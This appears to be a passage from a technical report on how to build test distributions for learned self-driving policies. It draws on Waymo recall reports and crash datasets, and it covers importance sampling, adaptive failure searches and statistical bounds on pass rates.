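The comparison depends on how well the researchers judged which crashes people would have reported. If they missed one in three of those crashes, Waymo's true rate would be 0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48 of the human rate, which is 52% lower instead of 68%. Waymo would therefore still have an advantage even if the error were fairly large. IIHS, which insurers fund, also has less reason to favour Waymo than Waymo does. Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths also shows an advantage, but it covers only the worst crashes. Neither comparison separates the learned parts of the system from the rest.

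### Crash sequences from Californian test drives

In *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) grouped 168 crashes of automated vehicles in California from 2015 to 2019 by their order of events, before they studied human crashes. Most of the automated vehicles had a test driver on board. Each was driving itself until the collision or until the system was switched off, by a person or automatically, shortly before.

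The researchers wrote each company's account as a list of two to five events in chronological order, such as "automated vehicle stops" followed by "other vehicle hits automated vehicle". These lists record the order in which the vehicles acted, whereas the strings for human crashes group codes by vehicle.

In 92% of the lists, another road user hit the automated vehicle. This happened after the vehicle stopped in 40% of all lists, after it began to move or continued forward in 21%, and after it began to slow down in 19%. Song and colleagues suggest that in such cases the vehicle may have done something other drivers did not expect.

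One of the seven clusters is called "Hesitation". In its typical sequence, the automated vehicle stops, moves off and stops again. A driver behind may see it move off and look away to check for cross traffic just as it stops again. The later network of human crashes could not produce this scenario, because NHTSA's coders record only one movement per vehicle before the crash. The coded record would show only a stopped or slowing car and the car that hit it.

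The Californian crashes are a poor guide to what the automated systems would have done on their own. The system was switched off before 41 of the crashes, so nobody knows whether it would have avoided them. It was switched off in 19 of these cases because the test driver was being cautious and in 16 in response to a reckless road user.

Crash rates also differed between the two largest fleets, with Cruise reporting 67 crashes per million test miles and Waymo 15. Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco and Waymo mostly in quieter places nearby, so the difference reflects the roads as well as the software. The reports don't separate learned from programmed decisions, so we can't tell whether hesitation came from a learned policy or a cautious rule.

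The mix of crashes has changed since then. About two thirds of the Californian crashes were rear-end crashes. In Wiacek's data, the share was 57% when a safety driver was present and the ADS was active at impact, but 25% when there was no safety driver. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 322 Californian crashes from 2018 to January 2024. Collisions with objects and non-motorised vehicles, such as bicycles, became more common and exceeded 20% in 2023. Li and colleagues presume this was because the vehicles were driving in more varied traffic. A test distribution based on the first few years of automated crashes would therefore already be out of date.

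### Thirteen drives into construction zones

Many of the best-documented failures of driverless cars caused no crash. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described 13 times its cars entered freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April 2026, where cars drove past signs closing a ramp. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, where cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

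Waymo said the system might fail to recognise a construction zone or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company stopped or restricted freeway driving and changed the software to recognise the zones better, give them more weight and slow down near them. All the affected cars had the new software by the end of June.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered another active closure, on a freeway near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway driving elsewhere and said the recent construction-zone incidents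 had caused no collisions or injuries.

A crash database would therefore contain none of these entries, even though the regulator considered them dangerous enough for a ban. The intersection data exclude work zones, so they would not have included these entries anyway.

The 13 entries in the recall report were also clustered on three days, with five on April 19 and seven on May 18. Human drivers may misread a closure too, but their habits and attention differ. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so if one fails at a particular layout, others are likely to fail there too. For estimating how often closures cause trouble, the 13 entries are therefore better treated as closer to three independent observations than to 13.

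Waymo filed two more recalls in November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

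The second recall closely resembles the invented example of a road closed by an officer. A person who briefly loses sight of the officer usually remembers the last instruction. But neither the closed lanes nor the hidden officer shows how often people fail in the same situation, so the ratio of the policy's failure rate to the human rate can't be calculated from these incidents.

### School buses, floods and chains

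Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and Waymo later issued a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that some cars had stopped for a bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing.

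Waymo's system had a feature to keep it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and moved on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The failure arose when two functions combined, at least one of which had worked acceptably before. A tester who had checked the old version with school buses would have had little reason to expect the problem. Waymo installed a fix by November 17, but NHTSA (2026) found that most of the incidents identified in its investigation happened after that date, and opened a further inquiry into whether the fix works. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall. However, a driver who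 passes a bus without hitting anyone leaves no crash record.

A different kind of fault appeared on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The system needed to stop once it had detected the water, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

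Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from roads and weather where such floods were likely. This narrowed the ODD without making the policy better at handling a flood. The share of a policy's failures that occur in a given situation can therefore fall because the cars encounter that situation less often, and the failures could return if the service later expands.

Waymo also recalled its software because its vehicles had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions from NHTSA's inquiry and nine that Waymo added, none with injuries. This was a recurring weakness, as Espeland's figures on chains and gate arms also suggest. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the objects, so it is unclear whether the fault was in perception or planning.

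A collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley shows how specific the conditions can be. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo wrote that such a collision required four things at once:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
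- No other object nearby would have made the car keep its distance.

A police report might record the pole and the alley, but it could not record the damage score, and an officer probably wouldn't know about the missing edge on Waymo's map. Even a suite with many pole crashes could miss this failure if the simulated maps always included a hard edge. The uniformity hypothesis assumes that failure rates are even within a cell, and this is a real case where they were not.

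Other incidents look more familiar. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran across a street near a school from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Children running out from behind parked vehicles are a well-known danger for human drivers, so a tester would find this scenario in pedestrian crash records, though not in the intersection network.

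### Can these failures be traced to learning?

None of the five Waymo recall reports identifies a learned component as the source of the fault. The form's field for the cause is empty in three reports and marked "not reported" in the other two, so any inference about the cause has to come from Waymo's descriptions of the defects.

The school-bus recall comes closest to identifying a cause. The feature for priority vehicles already existed, and the failure appeared only after Waymo changed the prediction method. Waymo does not say whether the new method relied on a learned model. If it did, training contributed to the failure. Even then, the car moved off because of how the system used the prediction, and a programmed rule could have kept it stationary whatever the prediction was.

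In the flood, the decision to continue could have come from a programmed limit on water depth or from a learned planner. In the construction zones, Waymo named both recognition and priorities as possible problems. The pole's damage score could have come from a learned classifier or from a formula. In each case, an engineer with access to the system could replay the recorded sensor data and replace one component at a time, but outsiders have neither the recordings nor the components. If the failure disappeared when only the learned part was changed, that part was necessary for the failure.

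The road evidence therefore comes from a system that is at least partly modular, with perception and prediction described as separate functions. It shows that automated driving can fail in situations that human crash records barely cover. It doesn't show that learning is the reason, because a car programmed without any learned components could also respond wrongly to cones or lack a rule for floods.

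When a policy is trained end to end, its failures are easier to attribute to learning as a whole but harder to trace to a particular part of the policy. DiffusionDrive's collisions in simulation are an example, because the policy had usually detected the other road user. The simulated encounters were deliberately dangerous, so the collisions show a weakness in learned planning but not how often it would matter on the road.

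Public crash reports are less informative about systems that need a human supervisor, whether or not those systems are trained end to end. Yan, Huang and He, in *A Comparison of Patterns and Contributing Factors*, collected the reports that companies filed with NHTSA up to November 2022, which covered 697 crashes with driver-assistance systems and 357 with an ADS after duplicates were removed. Companies withheld the description of what happened as confidential in 555 of the driver-assistance crashes (80%) and 80 of the ADS crashes (22%). (These figures follow the paper's table, since its text swaps the two groups.) Without that description, researchers usually can't tell whether a car missed a hazard or detected it and drove on.

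## How can the test distribution be corrected for a learned policy?

If a learned policy fails in different situations than people do, a tester needs to change the mix of tests or how the results are weighted. The tester can add automated vehicles' crashes to the network, build tests directly from those crashes, weight results by exposure, mix in a broader distribution, or search for the policy's own failures. Some of these corrections help find faults, while others help estimate how often the policy will fail on the road.

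### Adding automated crashes to the network

The simplest correction keeps the human shares as a starting point and updates them with crashes of vehicles that have an ADS. The usual tool is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to 1. The tester decides how many records, s, the human data should count for. If h is the human share of a crash type, and n of N new crashes belong to that type, the updated share is

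(s × h + n) / (s + N).

Crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up 18.6% of the human intersection crashes. If a tester gives the human data the weight of 200 records, it contributes 37.2 such crashes. Wiacek's 1,437 ADS crashes include about 43 more, so the updated share is (37.2 + 43) / (200 + 1,437), or 4.9%. In a suite of 1,000 tests, the number of these crashes falls from 186 to 49.

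The answer depends heavily on s. Counting the human data as 1,437 records gives 10.8%, and counting all 39,850 gives 18.1%. One way to choose s is to update the network with crashes up to a certain date and see which value best predicts the mix of crashes in the following months.

The two sets of crashes also differ in location and severity. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) made the comparison fairer by using crashes from the same years, restricting the human crashes to conditions in which ADS vehicles operate, and removing minor ADS crashes in several alternative ways. The share of turns across another's path in driverless vehicles' crashes was then 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. Multiplying 18.6% by those ratios gives 4.3% to 8.6%. The updated figure of 4.9% is within this range, but the 3% from the ADS records alone is below it.

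Jang used a language model to sort the companies' written accounts into crash types. NHTSA's coded fields can't show how well the model recognised turns across another vehicle's path, but it would have had to miss more than half of them to account for their lower share among ADS crashes. A cruder check using only the coded turning movements also showed a lower ADS share in the main comparisons, but not after Jang weighted the human crashes to match the ADS vehicles' driving conditions more closely.

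Pooling crash records across companies is doubtful because one company dominates the data. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation, Waymo accounts for 455 of 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024. That definition excludes Cruise's cars because Cruise reported a remote operator where Waymo reported none. Under the wider definition, which includes remote operators, Waymo's share is still 79%. Another company that updated its network with these records would mostly be testing its policy on the kinds of crashes Waymo's cars have.

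Companies' towing practices can also look like differences in driving. In Jang's full data set, only the ADS vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Jang attributes this to fleets collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Backing crashes look 10.3 times as common among ADS vehicles as among human drivers when any tow counts as a sign of severity, but no backing crashes remain when only tows of the other vehicle count.

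Pooling software versions causes a similar problem. In Wiacek's data, 5% of the crashes in 2021 involved a car without a safety driver, compared with 89% in the first half of 2025. A tester could give each year's crashes half the weight of the next year's, which would reduce the 1,437 records to the equivalent of about 780. But no fixed weighting suits every update, because some updates change the policy's failures far more than others.

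Updating the shares of crash types also leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Jang found that ADS vehicles were stationary at impact in 20% of their crashes on straight crossing paths, compared with 0.4% for human drivers in the same position. In the more severe rear-end crashes, ADS vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. The network would need a new variable for the ADS vehicle's role, with its own tables, and Wiacek's data contain fewer than 60 straight-crossing crashes for estimating them.

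A dangerous situation should not be tested less just because it makes up a smaller share of crashes. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes, the system still collided six times as the responding driver, and four of those collisions involved an oncoming car turning left. The update would cut tests of such turns by almost three quarters, so a tester who uses it should set a minimum number of tests for each severe crash type.

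### Building tests from automated vehicles' crash reports

Parashar and Fan built tests directly from ADS crash reports, without a Bayesian network. They described each of the 235 usable records (out of 2,295) by road type, the movements of both vehicles and whether there was a work zone. Of the 25 possible combinations of these features, 14 occurred. One combination, with both vehicles going straight through an intersection outside a work zone, accounted for 104 of the records. Only nine records involved work zones.

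They then sorted the records into 20 clusters, using these features and a numerical summary of each written account, and made one scenario per cluster. For each scenario, the language model GPT-5.2 rewrote the account and converted it into settings for the MetaDrive simulator. If the first run did not end in a collision, the model adjusted the settings once to bring the vehicles closer together. This worked in 14 of 16 cases. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the simulated road and movements matched all the intended features.

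The tested driver often hit the cones in work zones. It also had side collisions, and it sometimes braked repeatedly when the other car was still far away. Four scenarios ended in a collision before any adjustment. All four contained a work zone, although one had been included by mistake. A suite drawn from the intersection network would have missed the driver's weakness in work zones because that network excludes them.

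However, the tested driver was the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule-based formula that adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. It is unsurprising that such a driver has trouble with cones and with cars approaching from the side, and these failures are not evidence about learned policies. The formula also fails easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a simulation in which a vehicle cuts in front of a truck and the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position contains random errors. The formula crashed in 40.1% of the runs, while a commercial truck planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs.

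Making one scenario per cluster also changes the mix of crash types. Work zones account for three of the 20 clusters (15%) but only 3.8% of the records. A policy that failed only in those three would have a failure rate of 15% on the suite, but 3.8% if each cluster were weighted by its number of records. Using one scenario per cluster is better for finding faults, but the weighted rate better reflects the mix of reported crashes.

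Even the weighted suite would not reproduce that mix. The language model replaced crashes in which another driver rear-ended the ADS vehicle, because these hardly test the policy. Where a report contained no useful description, the model generated a plausible crash. These choices are sensible for a small set of tests, but they mean that the suite partly reflects the model's output instead of recorded crashes. The method also depends on crashes that have already happened, so it can't include the incidents in which Waymo's cars passed school buses without hitting anyone.

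### Weighting results by exposure

Another correction reweights the results of the same tests. If a tester draws situation x with probability q(x), and x makes up a share p(x) of real driving, each result in that situation gets the weight p(x) / q(x). Results from situations that are more common in the suite than on the road then count for less.

The exposure p(x) has to come from recordings of ordinary driving. Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, combined ten years of national crash data with SHRP 2, the American naturalistic driving study. They measured how often a turn at an intersection or driveway occurs at different levels of severity:

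| Data | Share with a turn at a junction |
|---|---|
| Random samples of routine driving | 2.3% |
| Near-crashes in the driving study | 12.7% |
| Crashes in the driving study | 19.4% |
| Vehicles in non-fatal police-reported crashes | 27.3% |
| Vehicles in fatal crashes | 13.3% |

Turns are thus about twelve times as common among the non-fatal crashes as in routine driving. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 tests from those crashes, 273 with turns and 727 without. If a policy fails 10% of the turns and 2% of the rest, its failure rate on the suite is 4.2%. With a weight of 0.084 for each turn and 1.34 for every other test, the rate falls to 2.2%.

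Neither figure is a failure rate for real driving, because weighting corrects only how often turns occur, and the tests still describe turns that ended in a crash. To test ordinary turns, the tester needs to know how turns usually unfold. Ali and colleagues found more than two million turns in the recordings and measured the speed and sideways acceleration in each. A tester can use such measurements to simulate ordinary turns, though a good policy will pass almost all of them.

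The study covers more than 3,500 drivers and about 34 million miles, but its roughly 32,000 random samples are too few to capture rare situations. A situation that occurs in a millionth of all driving would probably not appear in them at all. Researchers can search the full recordings instead if they can write a rule that detects the situation. For example, a rule can detect a turn from the car's rotation and the map, but it can't detect an officer's hand signal from that data.

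The recordings are also more than a decade old and show people driving their own cars, whose trips differ from those of taxis. The random samples exclude speeds below 5 mph, so they leave out stopped cars, but Wiacek found that the ADS vehicle was stationary in about 60% of crashes with the ADS engaged. A company's recordings of its own fleet would be a much better source for counting situations, but outsiders rarely have access to them.

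An average weighted by exposure can also hide a serious fault. Wiesbrock imagines an obstacle detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in ten billion people with light skin but two in 100 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average just about meets the requirement, although the detector misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. The tester has to check the requirement separately for each group, including groups the system rarely encounters.

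### Mixing in a broad distribution

A tester can keep most of the tests drawn from human crashes and spread the rest over all the situations the policy might meet. In the invented example, 80% of 3,000 tests could follow the human crash distribution, and 20% could be split evenly among left turns, following traffic and roads closed by an officer. Left turns and following traffic would then get 1,400 tests each, and closed roads would get 200.

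These 200 tests cover closed roads but probably won't reveal the fault. The policy crashes in one of every 1,000 encounters with a closed road, so the expected number of failures is 0.2, and the chance of seeing at least one is 18%. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester would need about 3,000 closed-road tests, which means about 45,000 tests in the whole suite.

The details of the tests can matter more than their number. Suppose the officer stands in front of a low sun in one of every 100 closures, and the policy crashes in one out of ten of those cases and in no others. The overall crash rate is still one in 1,000, but 200 tests that all had a low sun would produce 20 crashes on average. To run those tests, the tester has to suspect beforehand that a low sun matters or use a method that can discover it.

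Spreading tests evenly also requires a list of situations, and one that is missing from the list would still get no tests.

### Searching for the policy's own failures

Adaptive searches, in which the result of each test influences which test comes next, are popular in research. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of rare, high-risk driving situations, 87 of which proposed ways to identify or generate them.

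Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Collide*, gave an early example that also used a Bayesian network. In their main scenario, a car turns at an intersection and a cyclist crosses its path. The network has four variables: the cyclist's two starting coordinates, the direction of travel, and the distance to the car at which the cyclist starts moving. Given the car's route and target speed, written S, the probability of a scenario is

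P(x | S) × P(y | S) × P(direction | x, y, S) × P(distance | x, y, direction, S).

As in the crash network, each variable depends on its parents, but the researchers chose the arrows themselves and used small neural networks in place of the tables. No crash records are involved. The probabilities come from repeated attempts to make the tested driver crash:

1. The network draws a batch of 16 scenarios.
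2. The simulator runs each one with the tested driver.
3. Each scenario earns a reward, which is higher the closer the cyclist gets to the car. A collision adds 10 points, and starting the cyclist too close to the car's route costs 20.
4. The program changes the network so that scenarios with high rewards become more likely, and the process starts again.

The changes follow REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. A small bonus for variety makes the network less likely to produce the same scenario every time.

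The trained network caused collisions more reliably than scenarios designed by people, which tended to cause them only at certain speeds. But the tested driver was a simple program that followed a planned route, so the experiment shows that the search works but doesn't show how learned policies fail. Each run also found only some of the dangerous scenarios. For example, a cyclist could come from either side of the route, but the network tended to generate cyclists from only one. And since the reward didn't depend on how often cyclists behave in a given way, a very unlikely scenario could score as high as a common one.

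Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used a search program called Foresee to test two learned driving agents, InterFuser and TransFuser. InterFuser also has a safety controller that limits its actions. Foresee looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended without a collision. It then reruns the few seconds around each near miss with the nearest road user steering differently or replaced by another model of vehicle.

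With ten-second clips and up to four near misses per drive, Foresee found these collisions, averaged over three repetitions:

| Situation | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Road users cross in front of the car | 13 | 17 |
| An obstacle appears after a turn | 39 | 9 |
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 22 | 2 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 14 | 0 |
| Right turn with crossing traffic | 5 | 0 |
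| **Total** | **94** | **28** |

(The InterFuser column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) The program examined more near misses for InterFuser, 274 compared with 179, but this can't explain the different order of the situations. Left turns across oncoming traffic exposed many faults in one agent and none in the other. This is direct evidence that two learned policies need different tests even in the same simulated town.

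Foresee found 122 collisions across both agents, compared with 53 when the program chose moments at random. But trying every second of every InterFuser drive produced 233 collisions, and Foresee found only about 40% as many on those drives. The new steering angles were drawn evenly from the whole range that the simulator accepts, so the collision counts don't show how often such encounters would happen on the road.

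Warner and colleagues included this likelihood in the search for the commercial truck planner's failures. They added errors to the position at which the truck perceived the other vehicle, and a noise model gave each sequence of errors a probability. They wanted to find sequences that caused a collision, in proportion to how likely they were:

p(errors | collision) ∝ p(errors) if the truck collides, and 0 otherwise.

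Two methods were compared. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely errors that cause a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling generates many sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains its generator on them and repeats the process. After training, stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs and the diffusion method in 3.1%. Ordinary random errors had caused no collisions in 2,000 runs.

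Stress testing had the higher percentage, but its failures tended to follow a single pattern and required much less likely errors, so the percentage alone doesn't make it the better method. The diffusion method's failures were more varied and involved errors about as likely as those in the ordinary random runs. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the impact, so only the other five pointed to faults in the planner.

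The truck planner used a hierarchy of rules and mathematical optimisation, not a learned policy. The experiment therefore shows that search can find failures that random testing misses, even in a strong driving system, but it doesn't show which failures a learned policy would have. The search also varied only the perceived position of a nearby vehicle, so it could never have produced a scenario with a closed road.

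### From a search to a failure rate

Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is an estimate of how often the truck would crash, because both methods deliberately look for trouble. The weights used for exposure can correct for this. If the search draws test i with probability q(xᵢ), its probability in real driving is p(xᵢ), and f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate over n tests is

(1/n) × Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

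This method is called importance sampling. Suppose a policy always fails when an officer stands in front of a low sun, which happens in one of every 10,000 encounters. In 1,000 ordinary tests, the tester would probably never see this failure. If a search devotes half of its 1,000 tests to this situation, it finds 500 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

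The estimate becomes unstable when the search rarely samples another kind of failure. Suppose the policy also always fails at a certain layout of cones, which occurs in one of every 1,000 encounters but in only one of every 10,000 tests. The true failure rate is 11 in 10,000. About 90% of the time, a run of 1,000 tests will not include the cones, and the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000. If the cones appear once, that failure has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 101 in 10,000. The estimates average to the true rate over many runs, but nearly every individual run is far from it.

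In the usual case, the error doesn't show in the results, because about 500 failures all have the same small weight and the estimate looks precise. If the search never tries the cones, even the average over many runs is wrong. A method that settles on one pattern of failure can therefore find hundreds of collisions and still give a poor estimate of the failure rate.

Drawing some tests from real driving limits how large the weights can get. If a fifth of the tests follow the exposure distribution and the rest come from the search, q(x) is at least 0.2 × p(x), so no weight can exceed 5. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. In the example, the cones would appear about 2.8 times in 10,000 tests instead of once, and each failure would have a weight of about 3.6 instead of 10. The tester still needs many tests to get a stable estimate, but a single failure can't dominate it as easily.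 *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also combines importance sampling with adaptive exploration to certify failure probabilities.

Long sequences can have very large weights even when the search neglects no situation, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If the search makes each of 100 successive errors only 10% less likely than in real driving, the weight is (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰, or about 37,600. A tester can reduce this problem by searching over a few settings, such as the sun's height and the other car's speed, instead of choosing a separate error at every step.

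The weights also need a realistic p(x). Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution meant as an upper limit on permitted sensor error, rather than measuring the errors of real sensors. Weights based on it would estimate how often the truck crashes with the worst permitted sensor rather than its actual one. Foresee's random steering has no realistic distribution, so developers can use its collisions to find what to repair but can't convert them into a collision rate.

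### Writing down situations that no crash record contains

Wiesbrock proposes building the Bayesian network from stated knowledge instead of crash records. The modeller starts with an ontology, which lists what can occur in the ODD, and adds how common each item is overall and how some items depend on others. A program then calculates the network's probability tables. Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology.

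Suppose, for example, that it snows on 10% of days and 30% of days are cold. If snow and cold were independent, 7% of days would be both warm and snowy. The modeller adds the rule that it never snows on warm days, and the program has to satisfy this rule while keeping the totals at 10% snowy and 30% cold. The result is that 10% of days are cold with snow, 20% are cold without snow and 70% are warm without snow.

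When each variable has only two values, the totals and the rule leave one solution. In larger models many solutions fit, so the program needs another principle to choose among them. For instance, if temperature should roughly follow a curve over the day, the program picks the distribution closest to that curve that still keeps the stated totals. The modeller can then add noise to loosen the connection between temperature and time of day.

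This approach can include a road closed by an officer even if nobody has ever crashed at one. It can also reweight the results of an existing test suite by assigning each test to a class in the model and weighting its result by how common that class should be. Reweighting works only if the suite contains tests for every class that isn't negligibly rare, which rules out a suite drawn only from the intersection network.

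The difficulty is finding the numbers. For rain and fog, Wiesbrock suggests searching the internet or asking a meteorological institute. Wind speeds follow a known statistical curve, and railway institutes could supply data on the mix of lines and the sharpness of their bends. Where he has no data, he often treats all possibilities as equally likely. In his railway example, he distributes car speeds evenly and ignores that drivers usually slow down near a crossing. He presents these as simplifications for a demonstration, but a driving policy has to deal with how other road users actually behave.

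No institute publishes how often a car meets an officer closing a road. A tester could start with roadworks permits and police logs, but the best source would be the recordings of a fleet in the same city. An error in this frequency makes the crash estimate wrong too. In the invented example, the policy has 25 crashes in 100 million miles, ten of them on closed roads. If the tester overestimates the frequency of closures tenfold, the estimate rises to 115 crashes, even if every simulation is correct.

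A search can find conditions that the stated model leaves out, and the tester can then use the model to help estimate how often they occur. If a search shows that the policy fails when an officer stands in front of a low sun, the tester can add the sun's position to the closed-road part of the model and look for data on how often closures coincide with a low sun. Astronomical tables and street directions would show when drivers face a low sun, and dated closure records would show how many closures happened at those times. The tester would still need weather records, since the sun can't dazzle a camera through cloud.

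## What can a pass rate on such tests show?

Whichever distribution a tester chooses, the runs produce a pass rate. It estimates how often the policy would pass if the tester could run every scenario in that distribution. Write wₖ for the share of sequence type k and aₖ for the policy's failure rate in scenarios of that type. The failure rate over the whole distribution is

A = Σ wₖ aₖ.

If fₖ of the nₖ runs of type k end in failure, the tester replaces aₖ with fₖ / nₖ. Statisticians call the result a stratified estimate.

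### Fixing the number of runs per type

The variance of the stratified estimate is

Σ wₖ² aₖ(1 − aₖ) / nₖ.

If the tester instead draws n scenarios at random from the whole distribution and counts the failures, the variance is A(1 − A) / n. Take the invented district in which 80% of crashes are rear-end crashes and 20% are crossing crashes. A policy that fails 1% of the rear-end tests and 20% of the crossing tests has an overall failure rate of 4.8%. The standard error of a 1,000-run estimate depends on how the tester divides the runs:

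| Division of 1,000 runs | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.68 |
| 800 rear-end, 200 crossing | 0.63 |
| 500 of each, weighted by share | 0.50 |

Fixing the numbers at 800 and 200 removes the error from drawing too many or too few crossing crashes by chance. The equal split does better because the crossing results vary more and so need more runs. Random draws would need about 1,800 runs to match the equal split. The best division gives each type runs in proportion to wₖ√(aₖ(1 − aₖ)), which the tester can only estimate by running a small trial first.

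These standard errors don't include uncertainty in the shares. If the true share of crossing crashes could be anywhere from 18% to 22%, the policy's failure rate could be anywhere from 4.4% to 5.2%, however many simulations the tester runs.

Random draws can also miss a rare type. Type l7, in which a car runs off the road after a crossing collision, makes up 0.2% of all crashes but is among the six most frequent types in fatal crashes. The probability that 1,000 random draws contain no l7 crash is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%. For type e3, with eight records out of 39,850, it is 82%. A tester can avoid this by giving every type a minimum number of runs and weighting the results, but a minimum of ten for each of the 55 types takes 550 runs. Ten runs of a type without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

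### When no run fails

Kalra and Paddock's formula for clean miles also works for clean test runs. If a policy passes all n independent runs, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A thousand runs with no failures put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the policy's failure rate, and a single failure raises that bound to about 0.47%. These are rates per test scenario and can't be read as crashes per mile.

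The bound holds for random draws and for runs divided in proportion to the shares. It doesn't hold for the equal split in the district, where only 500 runs cover the rear-end scenarios that make up 80% of the crashes. A policy that fails up to 0.6% of rear-end scenarios could plausibly pass all 500, so the overall bound is 0.8 × 0.6%, or 0.48%. The equal split, which best measures a policy with many crossing failures, is therefore worse at showing that a policy almost never fails.

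Developers can do better than 3/n if they know how the system works inside. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method behind the approval of a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their simplified examples, three sensors each face 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The estimate for each sensor is

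(failures + 1) / (runs + 2),

which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. This is an average over the plausible failure rates, so it is lower than the 95% bound. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that the car doesn't brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate.

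The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If something blinds two of them at once in one of every 10,000 encounters, the true failure probability is about ten times the estimate. A policy trained end to end may also lack separate channels that a tester could measure and combine this way.

### Why repeated runs count for less

If the simulator and the policy always behave the same way, running one scenario 1,000 times gives one observation. Suppose a policy always fails in 5% of scenarios and passes the rest. With 1,000 different scenarios, the standard error of its failure rate is 0.7 percentage points. With 100 scenarios run ten times each, it is 2.2 points. If the policy passes all 1,000 of those runs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/100, or 3%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 different scenarios would give.

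Random sensor noise makes repeating a scenario somewhat more useful, because the repeats measure how often the policy fails in it. They provide no information about other scenarios, so using a new draw for each run gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate.

Passing a hard scenario doesn't show that a policy would pass easier versions of it, since autopilots sometimes fail the easier cases. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also warns against assuming that a policy which completes a manoeuvre would complete it from any point along the way. A policy might stop for a turning car if it has images of the car pulling away from the stop line, but fail to stop if the simulation begins a second later, with both cars already moving, because it has no earlier images to compare.

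### When can the tester stop?

Wiesbrock gives two rules for the number of runs, both of which assume that the tester draws scenarios independently from an accurate model of the ODD. One rule sets how precise the estimate must be. If p̂ is the measured failure rate and d the accepted error either way, then

n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose a policy may fail at most 1% of scenarios, the measured rate is 0.5%, and the accepted error is 0.2 percentage points. The tester needs about 4,800 runs, and the policy meets the requirement because 0.5% is below 1% − 0.2%. But if no run fails, p̂ is zero and the formula asks for no runs at all, so the tester has to use the 3/n bound instead.

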